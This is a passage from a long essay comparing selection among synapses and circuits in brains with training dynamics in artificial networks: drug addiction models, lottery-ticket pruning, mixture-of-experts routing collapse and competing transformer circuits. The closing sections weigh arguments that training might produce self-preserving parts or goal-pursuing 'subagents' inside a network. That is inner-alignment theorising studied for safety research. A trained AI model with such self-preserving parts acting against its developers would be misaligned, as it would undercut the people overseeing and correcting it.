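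Even a circuit that sustained its own seizures would lack a history of selection. In kindling, the experimenter chooses where to put the electrode, and the circuit there becomes excitable because of the current, not because it outlasted less excitable circuits. How closely kindling resembles human epilepsy is also debated, according to *Shared clinical and neural features of PTSD, dissociative disorders, and limbic epilepsy*.

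### Addiction

Addiction comes closer than any of these cases. People with an addiction may sincerely want to stop, know what the drug is doing to them, and take it anyway. Ainslie's theory of competing interests treats this as a conflict between rewards at different times. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist A. David Redish proposed instead that the drug corrupts the signal the brain learns from.

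Redish started from a standard theory of how animals learn what to do. The brain assigns a value to each situation, according to how much reward it expects to follow. After each action, it compares this expectation with the result. The difference, δ, is

δ = γ<sup>d</sup> × [R + V(next)] − V(now)

Here V(now) is the value of the situation before the action, V(next) is the value of the situation after it, and R is any reward received. The factor γ<sup>d</sup>, with γ between 0 and 1, reduces the value of rewards that take time d to arrive. The brain then adds a small fraction of δ to V(now). When a reward is exactly as good as expected, δ is zero and learning stops. Many neuroscientists think brief bursts of dopamine carry δ, because dopamine neurons respond to unexpected rewards but not to fully expected ones.

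Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the result was better than expected. Redish added this effect as a quantity D:

δ = max{γ<sup>d</sup> × [R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

Because δ can never fall below D, the brain treats every dose as better than expected. In Redish's simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. If the brain adds a tenth of δ each time, and we ignore delays and later rewards, the value of pressing a lever for food levels off at 1. Once the value of pressing a lever for the drug reaches 1, each further dose adds 0.0025, so another 400 doses raise it to 2. The model sets no limit on this growth, although Redish thought it highly unlikely that real brains would lack one.

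The simulated animals still chose an alternative reward over the drug if it was large enough, but the size required grew as they gained experience of the drug. When each reward became harder to obtain, they cut back on the drug only about half as steeply as on natural rewards.

Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, reviewed tests of these predictions. The model predicted that experienced animals would have two surges of dopamine, one when they saw a sign of the drug and another when they received it. Experimenters found both surges, though in different parts of the same brain region. The model also predicted that more doses would always increase the drug's value. Marks and colleagues tested this in 2010 by training rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removing one lever and reducing the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever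 should become more valuable because each dose still brings extra dopamine, but the results did not fit.

The third prediction concerned blocking. If an animal already knows that a light predicts food, and a tone is then added to the light, it learns little about the tone because the food is no surprise. In the model a drug is always a surprise, so animals should learn about the tone. In 2007 Panlilio and colleagues found that rats did not. In 2014 Jaffe and colleagues looked at individual rats and found that the minority that responded most strongly to nicotine did learn about the second signal when the reward was nicotine, but not when it was food. Redish takes this as a sign that the model applies to the few animals that become addicted, and not to the many that merely take drugs. That is plausible, but he suggested it after two predictions had failed, so it needs new tests.

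Other experiments cast doubt on whether most rats value cocaine so highly. Rats will press a lever far more times for cocaine than for sweetened water, yet most choose the sweetened water if they can have only one. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* proposes that cocaine, as a stimulant, makes rats press harder regardless of how much they value it. When the experimenters made another 23 rats wait ten minutes after each reward, long enough for the stimulation to wear off, the rats worked about as hard for cocaine as for sweetened water. Here too, a minority of rats choose cocaine even when they could have the alternative.

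*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) proposes a model of why people take drugs they no longer think worth taking. In the model, the brain represents an action at several levels, from abstract plans down to detailed habits, and each level learns partly from the one above. The drug adds a bias at every step, so the value of taking it is higher at each lower level. When a severe punishment followed the drug, the highest level came to value it negatively while the lowest still valued it positively. For food, the values at all levels agreed.

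Their model fits an experiment by Willuhn and colleagues on rats taking cocaine. Cues for the drug soon triggered dopamine in the lower part of the striatum, which Keramati and Gutkin link to abstract plans. In the upper outer part, which they link to habits, the response appeared only after extensive training. Damage to the lower part on the same side of the brain prevented this later response. This gives the supposed part a location, which the theories of Ainslie and of Pope and Turner do not. But the model's results come from a single simulated animal, and the experiment did not show that the rats disliked the cocaine they were seeking.

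A drug habit passes more of the tests than anything else in this section. It is self-perpetuating, because it leads to taking the drug, which releases dopamine, which strengthens the habit. It does serious harm to people who become addicted. And the habit arguably produces this harmful behaviour because the behaviour strengthens it, since a circuit that led to some other behaviour would not have gained the extra dopamine. Someone who counts any learned habit as a part could reasonably call this one self-serving.

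There are two reasons for caution. First, nobody has followed a set of competing circuits in one brain and shown that those leading to the drug displaced the rest. Garson acknowledged this gap when he suggested that addictive synapses might have a function of their own. Second, the drug habit grows stronger through the same normal process as a food habit, which is harmless because food is usually good for the animal. The fault lies in the reward signal, which the drug has separated from the animal's welfare, rather than in the circuit.

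People with an addiction are also inventive in pursuing the drug. But as Redish points out, someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is planning, not following a well-practised habit. This inventiveness comes from the person's general ability to plan, so it is not evidence that the habit itself pursues a goal.

Gambling could be a stronger case, because no chemical interferes with the signal. *Disordered gambling* criticizes Redish's 2004 model for implying that only drugs can create an addiction. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests that unpredictable rewards may have a similar effect, since the brain can never learn to expect them fully. Good and bad surprises should cancel out over time unless the brain learns more from wins than from losses, which it may well do. Redish noted in 2004 that dopamine neurons respond much less to a missing reward than to an unexpected one. In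 a later model, he and his colleagues proposed that a win raises the value of gambling, while a loss makes the gambler decide that the situation was different, for example that the machine was "cold", so the loss doesn't weaken the habit.

### Divided brains and divided genomes

Two other kinds of conflict inside a brain look relevant but have different origins. One occurs in people whose surgeons have cut the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. If a word appears only in the left half of their visual field, they may deny having seen anything while their left hand picks out the object the word names. In a few patients, one hand has undone a button that the other had just fastened. The surgery clearly divided control of behaviour, but neither half acquired its aims by outcompeting rivals, and neither grows stronger by interfering with the other.

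The evolutionary biologist David Haig describes a deeper conflict, between genes. In mammals, some genes are active only when inherited from the mother, and others only when inherited from the father. When a woman has children by different men, a gene that one child received from her has a one in two chance of being in the child's half-sibling, while a gene from the child's father has almost none. Natural selection can therefore favour paternal genes that make a child take more from its mother, and maternal genes that make it take less. Some of these genes are active in the brain, so Haig argues that they can pull its development, and perhaps a person's motives, in different directions. Such a gene can gain at the person's expense, but its effects evolved over many generations, because some versions left more copies than others. Learning cannot produce this conflict, because the conflict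 depends on which parent each gene came from, and experience cannot change that.

### What keeps neurons and synapses cooperative

While calling neurons selfish, Dennett also cited the biologist François Jacob's remark that every cell dreams of becoming two cells, and added that neurons are an exception. This may be the most important safeguard against selfish neurons. Mature neurons do not normally divide, so a neuron with a mutation that makes it greedier cannot pass the mutation on to daughter cells.

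Brain tumours show what happens without this safeguard. Their cells divide and mutate, the faster-growing ones become more common, and the person may die. A tumour is therefore a self-serving part of a brain in the full sense, though it usually develops from cells that can still divide and does not arise through learning. In *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, an online discussion of his idea, one participant argued that too little selection happens among neurons in a lifetime for selfishness to explain much about them beyond some brain cancers. They thought synapses were a more promising case because far more selection happens among them.

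Synapses do multiply in a loose sense, so they need other restraints. One restraint is that a synapse's reward usually comes from elsewhere. A synapse in the visual cortex cannot release dopamine to itself, and in Edelman's theory the value systems determine which changes last. In *Plasticity and selection in synaptic populations*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2013) makes a similar point about modulation in general. A synapse's chance of lasting depends partly on its activity, which depends in turn on modulating influences around it, and she suggests that these influences can enforce cooperation between synapses. As drugs show, this safeguard works only while the modulating signals reflect what is good for the animal.

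Cao also mentions synaptic homeostasis, in which a neuron adjusts its synapses to keep its overall activity steady. This prevents a runaway increase in activity, but it doesn't stop one synapse from growing stronger relative to the others. Suppose a neuron has four synapses, each with a strength of 1, and one of them doubles. The total is now 5, so the neuron multiplies every strength by 0.8 to bring it back to 4. The synapse that doubled now has a strength of 1.6 and the others 0.8 each, so its share of the total has risen from 25% to 40%. This adjustment protects the brain from seizures, but it also makes synapses compete, since one can grow only if others shrink.

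Animals also remove defective cells. Fruit fly cells carry surface markers that show whether they are in worse condition than their neighbours, and those in worse condition die. Eduardo Moreno's group found that this process eliminates surplus neurons in the developing eye. It also removes damaged neurons from the brains of flies that produce a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and blocking the process made those flies worse. In early mouse embryos, cells with less of a growth-promoting protein called Myc than their neighbours die in a similar way.

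This safeguard compares cells with one another, so in principle a cell could exploit it. When experimenters gave some cells in a fly or a mouse embryo extra Myc, those cells replaced normal neighbours that would otherwise have survived. This did no visible harm in the mouse embryos. But a cell that only appeared to be in good condition could benefit in the same way, and the process would then eliminate the healthier cell. The safeguard also tests cells rather than synapses, so it would not detect a healthy neuron with a harmful set of synapses.

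### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

None of the experiments on eyes, hands, seizures or drugs was designed to find a self-serving part. Hubel and Wiesel wanted to know how experience affects vision, and Schone and colleagues wanted to know whether body maps change. Research with other aims could easily miss such a part, especially one that did only mild harm. If a group of neurons silenced its neighbours and so slightly worsened an animal's eyesight, the effect would look like ordinary variation between animals. The lack of a clear case in these studies is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

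The evidence is better against self-serving parts that are both common and seriously harmful. A human brain keeps trillions of changeable synapses working together for decades. If competition among them often produced parts that spread and harmed the brain, most old people would show obvious signs of it. Natural selection among animals should also have kept such parts rare.

But natural selection could do this only for conditions that ancestral animals met often. A healthy eye sewn shut for weeks, years of piano practice, an electrode deep in the brain, a purified drug and a slot machine are all recent inventions, and brains have had no chance to evolve protection against them. An experimenter looking for a self-serving part would do better to start with conditions like these than with an animal living much as its ancestors did. Drug-seeking in the minority of rats that prefer cocaine to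 sweetened water would be a good first case, because methods now exist for following individual synapses over weeks of learning. The experimenter could record which synapses the drug strengthens, check whether their neighbours weaken as a result, and then reverse the change to see whether the rat goes back to choosing the water.

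## Whether training selects among the parts of an artificial network

Competition among the parts, if there is any, should be much easier to find in an artificial network than in a brain. A program can save every weight after every step of training, and researchers can repeat the training with a single change, whereas no experimenter can yet record every synapse in a rat that is learning to seek cocaine. At first sight, ordinary gradient descent does not look much like competition, because it adjusts all the weights together and removes none of them.

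### The case that training is selection

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, suggest that training a network is a form of selection. Most modern networks start with many more random weights than their tasks need. Erden and Faltings see these weights as a pool of variation, like the surplus synapses of a young brain. Gradient descent amplifies the ones that reduce the error and weakens the others, until a useful pattern stabilises.

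The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes a more mathematical case. Frank starts from the Price equation and derives a formula that covers both natural selection and gradient descent:

Δθ = M × f + b + ξ

In biology, θ is the average of some trait in a population, and in a network it is a weight. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to θ, and the metric M determines how far a given force moves θ. The bias b covers changes from other sources, such as momentum, which carries part of one training step into the next. The last term, ξ, is random noise.

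For natural selection, M is the variance of the trait. In the earlier example of neuronal groups with responses of 2, 4 and 6, the variance is about 2.67, and the multiplier on a group's influence rises by 0.25 for each extra unit of response. Their product, 0.67, is how much the average response rose. For gradient descent, M is the step size. A single weight of 4, with a slope of 0.25 and a step size of 2.67, also rises by 0.67. Frank gets from the first case to the second by letting the variants cluster more tightly around their average until the population is effectively a single point.

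Frank calls the formula "simply a notational partition" of change. Because it can describe any change, it cannot be used to show that a particular change came about by selection. Frank also distinguishes methods that keep a population of alternatives from those that update a single set of weights, as ordinary training does.

### Weights that change instead of competing

The two cases differ at the next step. After one round, the strongest group has gained influence and the variance of the responses has fallen to about 2.22. The same slope then raises the average by only 0.56, and further rounds cannot take it past 6. The single weight can rise by another 0.67, and if the slope stays the same it will soon pass 6. Training can produce a strength of 7 even if nothing had that strength before, so it counts as instruction by the test of whether the right variant existed before the signal arrived.

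One could instead treat the weights inside one network as the population, as Erden and Faltings do. Each weight then counts once before a training step and once after it. No weight gains a larger share of the population, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and all the change comes from changes in the weights themselves. If a weight starts at 0.3 and ends at −0.5, training has turned an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one without amplifying or eliminating it.

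Erden and Faltings themselves point out another difference. Ordinary training draws on its initial variation only once and cannot produce more. If engineers later train the network on a new task, the new gradient changes weights throughout the network and destroys much of what it had learned. Changeux's original theory has a similar limit, though its surviving synapses preserve old memories.

The starting weights may still matter a great deal. If training mostly uses structures that exist by chance at the start, describing it as selection would be roughly right, even though the weights also change. Researchers have tested this by looking for such structures.

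### Choosing among random weights

Engineers have long known that they can remove many connections from a trained network and lose little accuracy. But when they trained the smaller network from scratch, it did worse. *Quantum Neuron Selection* (Whitaker, 2022) describes how Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin got around this in 2019. Frankle and Carbin trained a full network, removed the connections with the smallest final weights, and reset the remaining ones to the values they had before training. When they trained this smaller network, it did as well as the full one. They called such a subnetwork a winning lottery ticket because it happened to start with good weights.

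The connections in this procedure compete for places in the smaller network, and the researchers judge them by the size of their final weights. They can do this only after gradient descent has trained the whole network, so the result is better evidence that starting weights matter than that ordinary training works by picking tickets. In 2020 Frankle, Carbin and others found that in larger networks the method worked only if they reset the weights to their values from shortly after training began, so some of what makes a ticket win evidently comes from early instruction.

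Other researchers did not train the weights at all. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues published a method called edge-popup, which gives every connection in a random network a score. At each step, the program uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer, measures the error, and adjusts the scores but not the weights. In a WideResNet-50 network with random weights, the method found a subnetwork that recognised photographs as well as ResNet-34, a smaller network trained in the normal way. According to Whitaker, mathematicians have proved that a random network twice as deep as a target network, and wider by a factor that grows only logarithmically, almost certainly contains a subnetwork that closely approximates the target.

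Edge-popup does select among weights, since every surviving weight existed at the start. A layer with 1,000 connections has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible subnetworks, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, so trying them at random to find the right one is hopeless. Edge-popup can find it because it adjusts the connections' scores by something close to gradient descent. Its selection of weights therefore relies on instruction, since each score receives a signal specifying which way to move.

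Whitaker mentions Edelman's theory as a biological reason to build networks this way. In a one-page abstract in a conference collection edited by Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar (2019), Darrell Whitley also sees a close link, but he thinks Edelman was wrong to rely on selection among groups, which is rare and unstable in nature. Whitley prefers to search for small combinations of random neurons that work well together. Selection among groups of animals is unstable largely because selfish members can outbreed cooperative ones. Neurons in a group do not breed, so his criticism does not carry over easily to brains.

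*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) examines small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as they learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy whatever followed it. A circuit that does this is called an induction head. The team confined the training of a two-layer network to four directions in the space of possible weights, and the network learned much as it did without the restriction, so those four directions were in effect a winning ticket.

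A three-layer network can build an induction head from any two of its layers, so three circuits are possible. The starting weights determined which circuit won, and near some boundaries a small change in them changed the winner. But the circuit with the largest starting weights did not necessarily win. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large starting weight in a competing circuit. Musat and colleagues suggest that this weight strengthened the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which held back the one in layers 1 and 3. They add that researchers still disagree about whether the starting weights alone are enough to predict winning tickets.

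### Removing connections and growing new ones

If ordinary training runs out of variation, engineers can add more. In 2018, Decebal Mocanu and colleagues proposed a way to do this in networks that have only a small fraction of the possible connections at any time. Suppose a layer has 1,000 of 10,000 possible connections. After each pass through the training data, the program might remove the 300 weakest and add 300 new ones elsewhere, then continue with gradient descent. The connections compete for 1,000 places, and the designers again chose the size of the weight as the criterion for keeping them.

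The 2018 method added new connections in random places. RigL, a 2020 method, adds them where the gradient is largest, which is where a new connection would reduce the error fastest. Random regrowth produces blind variation for selection to work on, as in Changeux's successive waves of synapses, whereas RigL uses the gradient to direct growth. Quartz and Sejnowski disagreed with their critics about whether growth in brains is random or directed.

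Size is an imperfect standard. Suppose two units are always active together and connect to the same neuron with weights of 5 and −5. Their effects cancel, so removing both connections would not affect the network, yet both are large enough to survive every round. A new connection that could become useful starts out weak and may disappear before it has time to grow.

*Pruning as Evolution* (Shah and Khan, 2026) reports that repeated rounds of pruning require too much computation for the largest language models. Two methods from 2023, SparseGPT and WANDA, instead remove weights from a trained model in a single round, without retraining it.

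Continual backpropagation, which Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, replaces whole units. They had found that networks gradually lose the ability to learn. In one test, a network had to learn to distinguish a new pair of image categories in each task. With ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network without hidden layers.

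Their remedy keeps a running measure of each unit's usefulness, based on its activity and the strength of its outgoing connections. The program periodically replaces the least useful unit, about once every 20 steps in a layer of 500 units with a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000 per step. The new unit gets random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so that it does not disturb the rest of the network. The program does not replace the new unit for a while. With this addition, networks kept learning through thousands of tasks.

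This comes closer than ordinary training to the repeated rounds of growth and loss that Kilgard proposed for the cortex. It still lacks heredity, because each new unit is generated at random rather than copied from a successful one. Units compete for a limited number of places, and selection again depends on how much a unit influences the next layer rather than how much it helps. In practice, influential units are usually helpful, because gradient descent keeps correcting influences that increase the error.

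### Neurons with a population size

Shah and Khan tried to make extinction a part of training itself. They trained a small network with 768 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Each neuron had a "population mass", p, which started at 1 and multiplied the neuron's weights. After every update to the weights, the program changed each mass by

Δp = η × p × (φ − φ̄)

where φ is the neuron's fitness and φ̄ is the average fitness, weighted by mass. Biologists use the same equation to describe how types become more or less common in a population. The changes add up to zero, so a neuron can gain mass only if others lose it. For fitness, Shah and Khan used the size of the slope of the error with respect to p, minus a small penalty for having a large mass. They expected that neurons contributing little would fade away.

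After 20 passes through the data, every mass was still above 0.6, so Shah and Khan themselves removed the neurons with the lowest masses.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.1% |
| 35% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 92.9% |
| 45% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 88.3% |

Shah and Khan conclude that selection had produced a meaningful ranking of the neurons. To establish that, they would need to compare their accuracy figures with the accuracy after removing the same number of neurons at random. The results for each version of the method also come from a single run. Two of the three versions gave identical results, which Shah and Khan take as a sign of stability, but they print the same equations for both.

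The settings may explain why nothing went extinct. Shah and Khan set η to 0.0005 and limited the selection signal to 0.1. If this limit applied to the gap between a neuron's fitness and the average, no neuron could lose more than 0.005% of its mass in one step. After twenty passes, or about 9,380 steps, even the least fit neuron would have kept about 63% of its mass. More than a third of the neurons ended up close to that floor. They may have been heading for extinction, but at this rate a neuron would take nearly 200 passes to fall to 1% of its starting mass. Like the 2022 network built on Changeux's theory, which counted weak synapses as eliminated, the experiment does not show what happens when a network actually loses parts as it learns.

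The fitness measure uses the size of the slope and ignores its sign, so a neuron that would increase the error if it had more mass is as fit as one that would reduce the error by the same amount. For example, if raising neuron A's mass by 0.01 lowers the error by 0.001, and raising neuron B's mass by 0.01 raises the error by 0.001, both have a slope of size 0.1 and gain mass equally. Gradient descent on the weights would probably soon make B less harmful. Without gradient descent, neurons would gain mass for having any effect on the error, whether helpful or harmful.

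### Experts that compete for inputs

Some networks contain parts that compete during ordinary training, even though no one removes any of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of weights but use only some of them for each input. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) described layers with up to thousands of experts, which share the same design but have separate weights. Several language models released in 2026 use the same basic idea.

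Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the router gives every expert a score and picks the few with the highest scores. Only those experts process the token and learn from it. An expert that receives more tokens therefore gets more training, and as it improves, the router learns to send it even more tokens.

An invented example shows how quickly a small lead can grow. Experts A and B start with equal abilities, but the router's random starting weights send A 55 of the first 100 tokens. Each token an expert processes raises its score by 0.02. If A's score exceeds B's by g, the router sends A a share of 1/(1 + e<sup>−g</sup>) of the next 100 tokens.

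| Round | A's lead in score | Tokens to A | Tokens to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 69 | 31 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 83 | 17 |
| 5 | 2.85 | 95 | 5 |
| 6 | 4.64 | 99 | 1 |

Real routers behave similarly unless engineers intervene. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that they usually send tokens, and therefore gradients, to only a small subset of the experts. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) calls this routing collapse. The whole model performs worse because most of its experts learn little and the heavily used ones become bottlenecks.

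One remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the error. A common version multiplies the fraction of tokens each expert receives by the average probability the router gives that expert, then adds up the products and multiplies the total by the number of experts. In the example, the penalty would be 1.01 for a 55/45 split and 1.96 for 99/1. The minimum is 1, for an even split. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the penalty can conflict with useful specialisation. If most of a text is computer code, for instance, the best expert for code should get most of the tokens.

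Many recent models therefore rely mainly on a different method, which gives each expert an adjustable bias. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when choosing experts, but ignores it when combining their outputs. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) gives the rule for changing it after each training step:

b<sub>i</sub> ← b<sub>i</sub> + u × sign(1/E − ℓ<sub>i</sub>)

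E is the number of experts, so 1/E is a fair share, and ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the share that expert i received. The sign is +1 if the expert had less than its fair share and −1 if it had more. Suppose u is 0.2 in the example. After the first round, A's bias falls to −0.2 and B's rises to 0.2, which cancels A's lead of 0.40 and brings the split to almost exactly 50/50. But if A is still even slightly ahead, each bias changes by 0.2 again, and the split overshoots to about 40/60.

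Real models use a much smaller u, but overshooting still causes trouble late in training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) explains that the biases can never settle exactly on the right values because every adjustment is the same size. Trinity Large's designers added momentum, which averages out some of the back-and-forth. The Beam model's engineers started with u at 0.001 and, after a warm-up period, gradually reduced it to zero by the end of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says this made routing significantly more stable.

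Most of these models also keep a weak penalty to stop a single text from overloading one expert. DeepSeek-V3, which helped popularize the bias method, kept one too, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects the common claim that it had no balancing penalty. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V3's successor combines biases with a slight penalty, but in its first few layers a fixed formula assigns each token to experts by the token's identity number, so the experts there do not compete for tokens.

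The experts compete for tokens and the training that comes with them. Two standards apply, because the router learns its scores from the prediction error, while the engineers' rule favours equal loads regardless of merit. Without intervention, an expert like A is a self-perpetuating part that makes the whole model worse. But A is not self-serving, because it did nothing to attract the tokens that made it succeed. If B had started with 55 tokens, B would have won in the same way. A also has no goal. When engineers lower its bias, it receives fewer tokens and has no other way to get them back.

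### Circuits that starve one another

Unlike experts, which are separate by design, the circuits that form in an ordinary transformer have no built-in boundaries. They can still compete because they learn from the same errors. Once one circuit predicts an example correctly, little error remains for another to learn from.

Musat and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for two ways of predicting the next symbol. A network can memorise which symbol usually follows which, or it can use an induction head to look up what followed the symbol earlier in the same text. Their two-layer network learned to memorise first, which reduced the induction head's gradient to a fraction r + (1 − r) × v of what it would otherwise have been. Here r is the share of rare symbols that the network cannot memorise, and v is how often a common symbol has an unusual successor. If both are 10%, the fraction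 is 19%. The induction head still formed, but later. Its gradient also grew in proportion to the number of times the relevant pair of symbols appeared in a text.

Training may favour a circuit other than the one that would have been better in the end. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of symbols, each generated by one of K rules. Each rule specified the probability of each symbol given the one before it. A network could memorise the K rules and work out which one applied, or it could estimate the probabilities from the current sequence. Only the second approach works for rules that were absent from training.

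With fewer than about 94 rules, the networks memorised, and with more, they learned the general method. Near the boundary, 64 networks that differed only in their random start split into two camps. Some learned the general method early, while others had not learned it after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this with a simple equation, in which the network's prediction is

π = g × π<sub>a</sub> + (1 − g) × π<sub>b</sub>

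When a network averages the predictions of two circuits, a and b, with weight g on a and 1 − g on b, training raises g whenever a predicts better. Training also multiplies a's gradient by g and b's by 1 − g. Other things being equal, the circuit with more weight therefore learns faster, and a small early lead can decide which circuit ends up with most of the weight. If g reaches 0.9, for example, b learns at a ninth of the rate of a.

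To test this, the team slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing what the network could compute. The boundary moved to about twice as many rules. When they sped up memorisation by telling part of the network which rule applied, the boundary moved about tenfold. Both results fit a race between the circuits, and would be hard to explain if the network ended up with whichever method suited the data best. The mathematics of such races can closely resemble that of ecology. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) finds that parts of a simpler network follow a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for species that compete for the same resources.

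The memorising circuit gains by lowering the training error, which is the only standard in training. When it wins, it does harm from the viewpoint of someone who wants the network to cope with new rules, but it doesn't worsen the training error, at least at first. Even so, in Gibson and colleagues' equation, a circuit can hold back its rival only by predicting better. A circuit would gain nothing from interfering with its rival in a way that didn't improve any predictions.

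### Rivals that help each other

Competing circuits can also share parts. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer transformer two labeled images of handwritten characters and a third image to label. The third always showed the same character as one of the first two, though usually in a different drawing. The network could find the matching image and copy its label, or it could remember the character's label from training and pick it from the two shown. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels, so that a network that copied would give the swapped label and one that remembered would give the label from training.

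At first the network mostly copied. Between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, it used both strategies in changing proportions, and after that it relied on memory. The strategies competed for the first layer. The network copied when the attention heads in that layer carried information forward from the previous item, and relied on memory when each head attended to its own position. The second layer hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues put its final weights into earlier versions of the network, they behaved almost as before.

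This sharing helped the strategy that eventually lost. A new network struggled to learn at all on data that only copying could solve, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a finished network that relied on memory. The finished network had once copied too, so its second layer might have retained something from that time. To rule this out, the team took second layers from a network trained on data that only memory could solve. These also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million examples into training. After that, they had apparently become too specialised.

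So copying appeared because the network was building another strategy, and disappeared when that strategy was complete. Attention heads can go through a similar change in the opposite order. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), the heads first compete to learn the same pattern. Later, when one head begins to learn something new, the others adjust to cancel the unwanted part of its output.

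Singh and colleagues thought that copying gave way to the memory strategy because having to match two different drawings of the same character made it slightly less accurate in the long run. To test this, they made the third image in the training data identical to one of the first two, which made matching easier and left the memory strategy as good as before. Copying then lasted to the end of training, and in a larger network with 12 layers it showed no sign of fading.

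## What the evidence from brains implies for trained networks

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the strategy that predicted the training labels slightly better eventually became dominant, and neither strategy gained by harming the network. But those networks had at most 12 layers and were trained on a single simple task. Brains are much larger and have a far longer history, and people can use these differences to argue for opposite conclusions about what training might produce.

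### Two arguments from the same brains

The reassuring argument starts from the lack of a confirmed case:

1. The parts of brains compete in enormous numbers, with trillions of synapses in every human brain.
2. Nobody has confirmed that this competition ever produced a self-serving part.
3. Training a network resembles this competition closely enough for the comparison to hold.
4. Therefore, training is unlikely to produce a self-serving part.

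The worrying argument combines two online posts. Quintin Pope made the case about brains in an answer to *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, and Ryan Kidd suggested the link to networks in *Selection processes for subagents*.

1. The brain gradually removes circuits that it does not use.
2. A circuit that steers behaviour towards situations where the brain uses it will therefore last longer, so most surviving circuits, including those behind human values, tend to preserve themselves.
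3. Training a network may involve the same kinds of selection.
4. Therefore, training may produce self-preserving parts too.

Both conclusions could be true, since a part can preserve itself without harming the whole.

### Whether pruning explains human values

Pope's main example is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward circuits directly. The idea makes many people uneasy, though they should welcome it if they only wanted reward. Pope suggests that nothing would keep a person's present values in place once the brain had found a much better source of reward, so the circuits behind those values steer the person away. Another participant in the discussion explained the unease more simply, arguing that a wireheaded person would be vulnerable and might end up with less pleasure in the long run.

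Pope also thought that values learned early defend their influence against later ones. Someone who learned as a child not to steal may later consider utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness. The earlier value could lead them to reject utilitarianism, to ignore it on questions of theft, or to adopt a version with a rule against stealing. But anyone trying to make their beliefs consistent would have the same options, even if no circuit were defending itself.

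Pope argued that people feel some hesitation about a world without pain or war because their circuits for processing these things would be useless there. This leads to a more distinctive prediction, that people who deal with such things more often should hesitate more. A nurse who has spent thirty years on a burns ward should therefore be more reluctant than most people to see burns disappear, which seems unlikely. Another participant suggested that the hesitation comes instead from a general liking for variety, which predicts no such difference. However, Pope allows that other values can outweigh the hesitation, so a nurse who welcomed the change would not refute the theory.

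The step from pruning to self-preservation also depends on how many circuits would otherwise be idle. Suppose a brain has 1,000 circuits, and 50 of them happen to steer behaviour towards their own use. If everyday life uses 600 circuits anyway, including 30 of the 50, then those 600 survive, and the other 20 survive by steering. Only 50 of the 620 survivors, or 8%, steer behaviour towards their own use. If everyday life uses just 40 circuits, including 2 of the 50, then 88 survive, and the 50 that steer make up 57% of them. Pope's claim about "most" circuits therefore requires either that nearly all circuits would otherwise be idle or that this kind of steering is common to begin with.

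Beren Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) offers a rival account, in which values are mainly concepts that people learn through language. Reward and copying what other people approve of both tie these concepts to behaviour. If Millidge is right, a person may go on valuing honesty because others keep praising it, without any circuit having caused its own continued use.

Even if Pope is right, the result may not be bad. *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* accepts the theory and argues that if values are bargains among many fairly simple circuits, moderate changes in each circuit's strength should not ruin the outcome. The essay describes a version of someone who grew up with the rewards for spiders and small fluffy animals swapped, and predicts that this version and the original would mostly get along.

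### Whether training favours parts with goals

Kidd lists five pressures that might divide a mind into "subagents", meaning parts that each pursue their own objective. One is speed. An animal that may have to fight or flee can save time by preparing both plans at once in separate circuits, then choosing when it sees how strong the predator is. Another is that an animal's needs change independently, so it may be easier to learn separate circuits for finding food and avoiding predators. A brain that has to predict other people may also build small models of them and begin to act on those models. Parts that criticise one another may also perform better than a single part would.

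The remaining pressure toward small circuits is that training may find several of them more easily than one large one. Suppose each weight in a circuit has a 50% chance of being suitable. Four circuits of 10 weights each would then all be present in one of every 2<sup>40</sup> random networks. A single circuit of 60 weights that does the same work would be present in one of every 2<sup>60</sup>, making it about a million times rarer. This calculation is only suggestive, because gradient descent does not pick networks at random.

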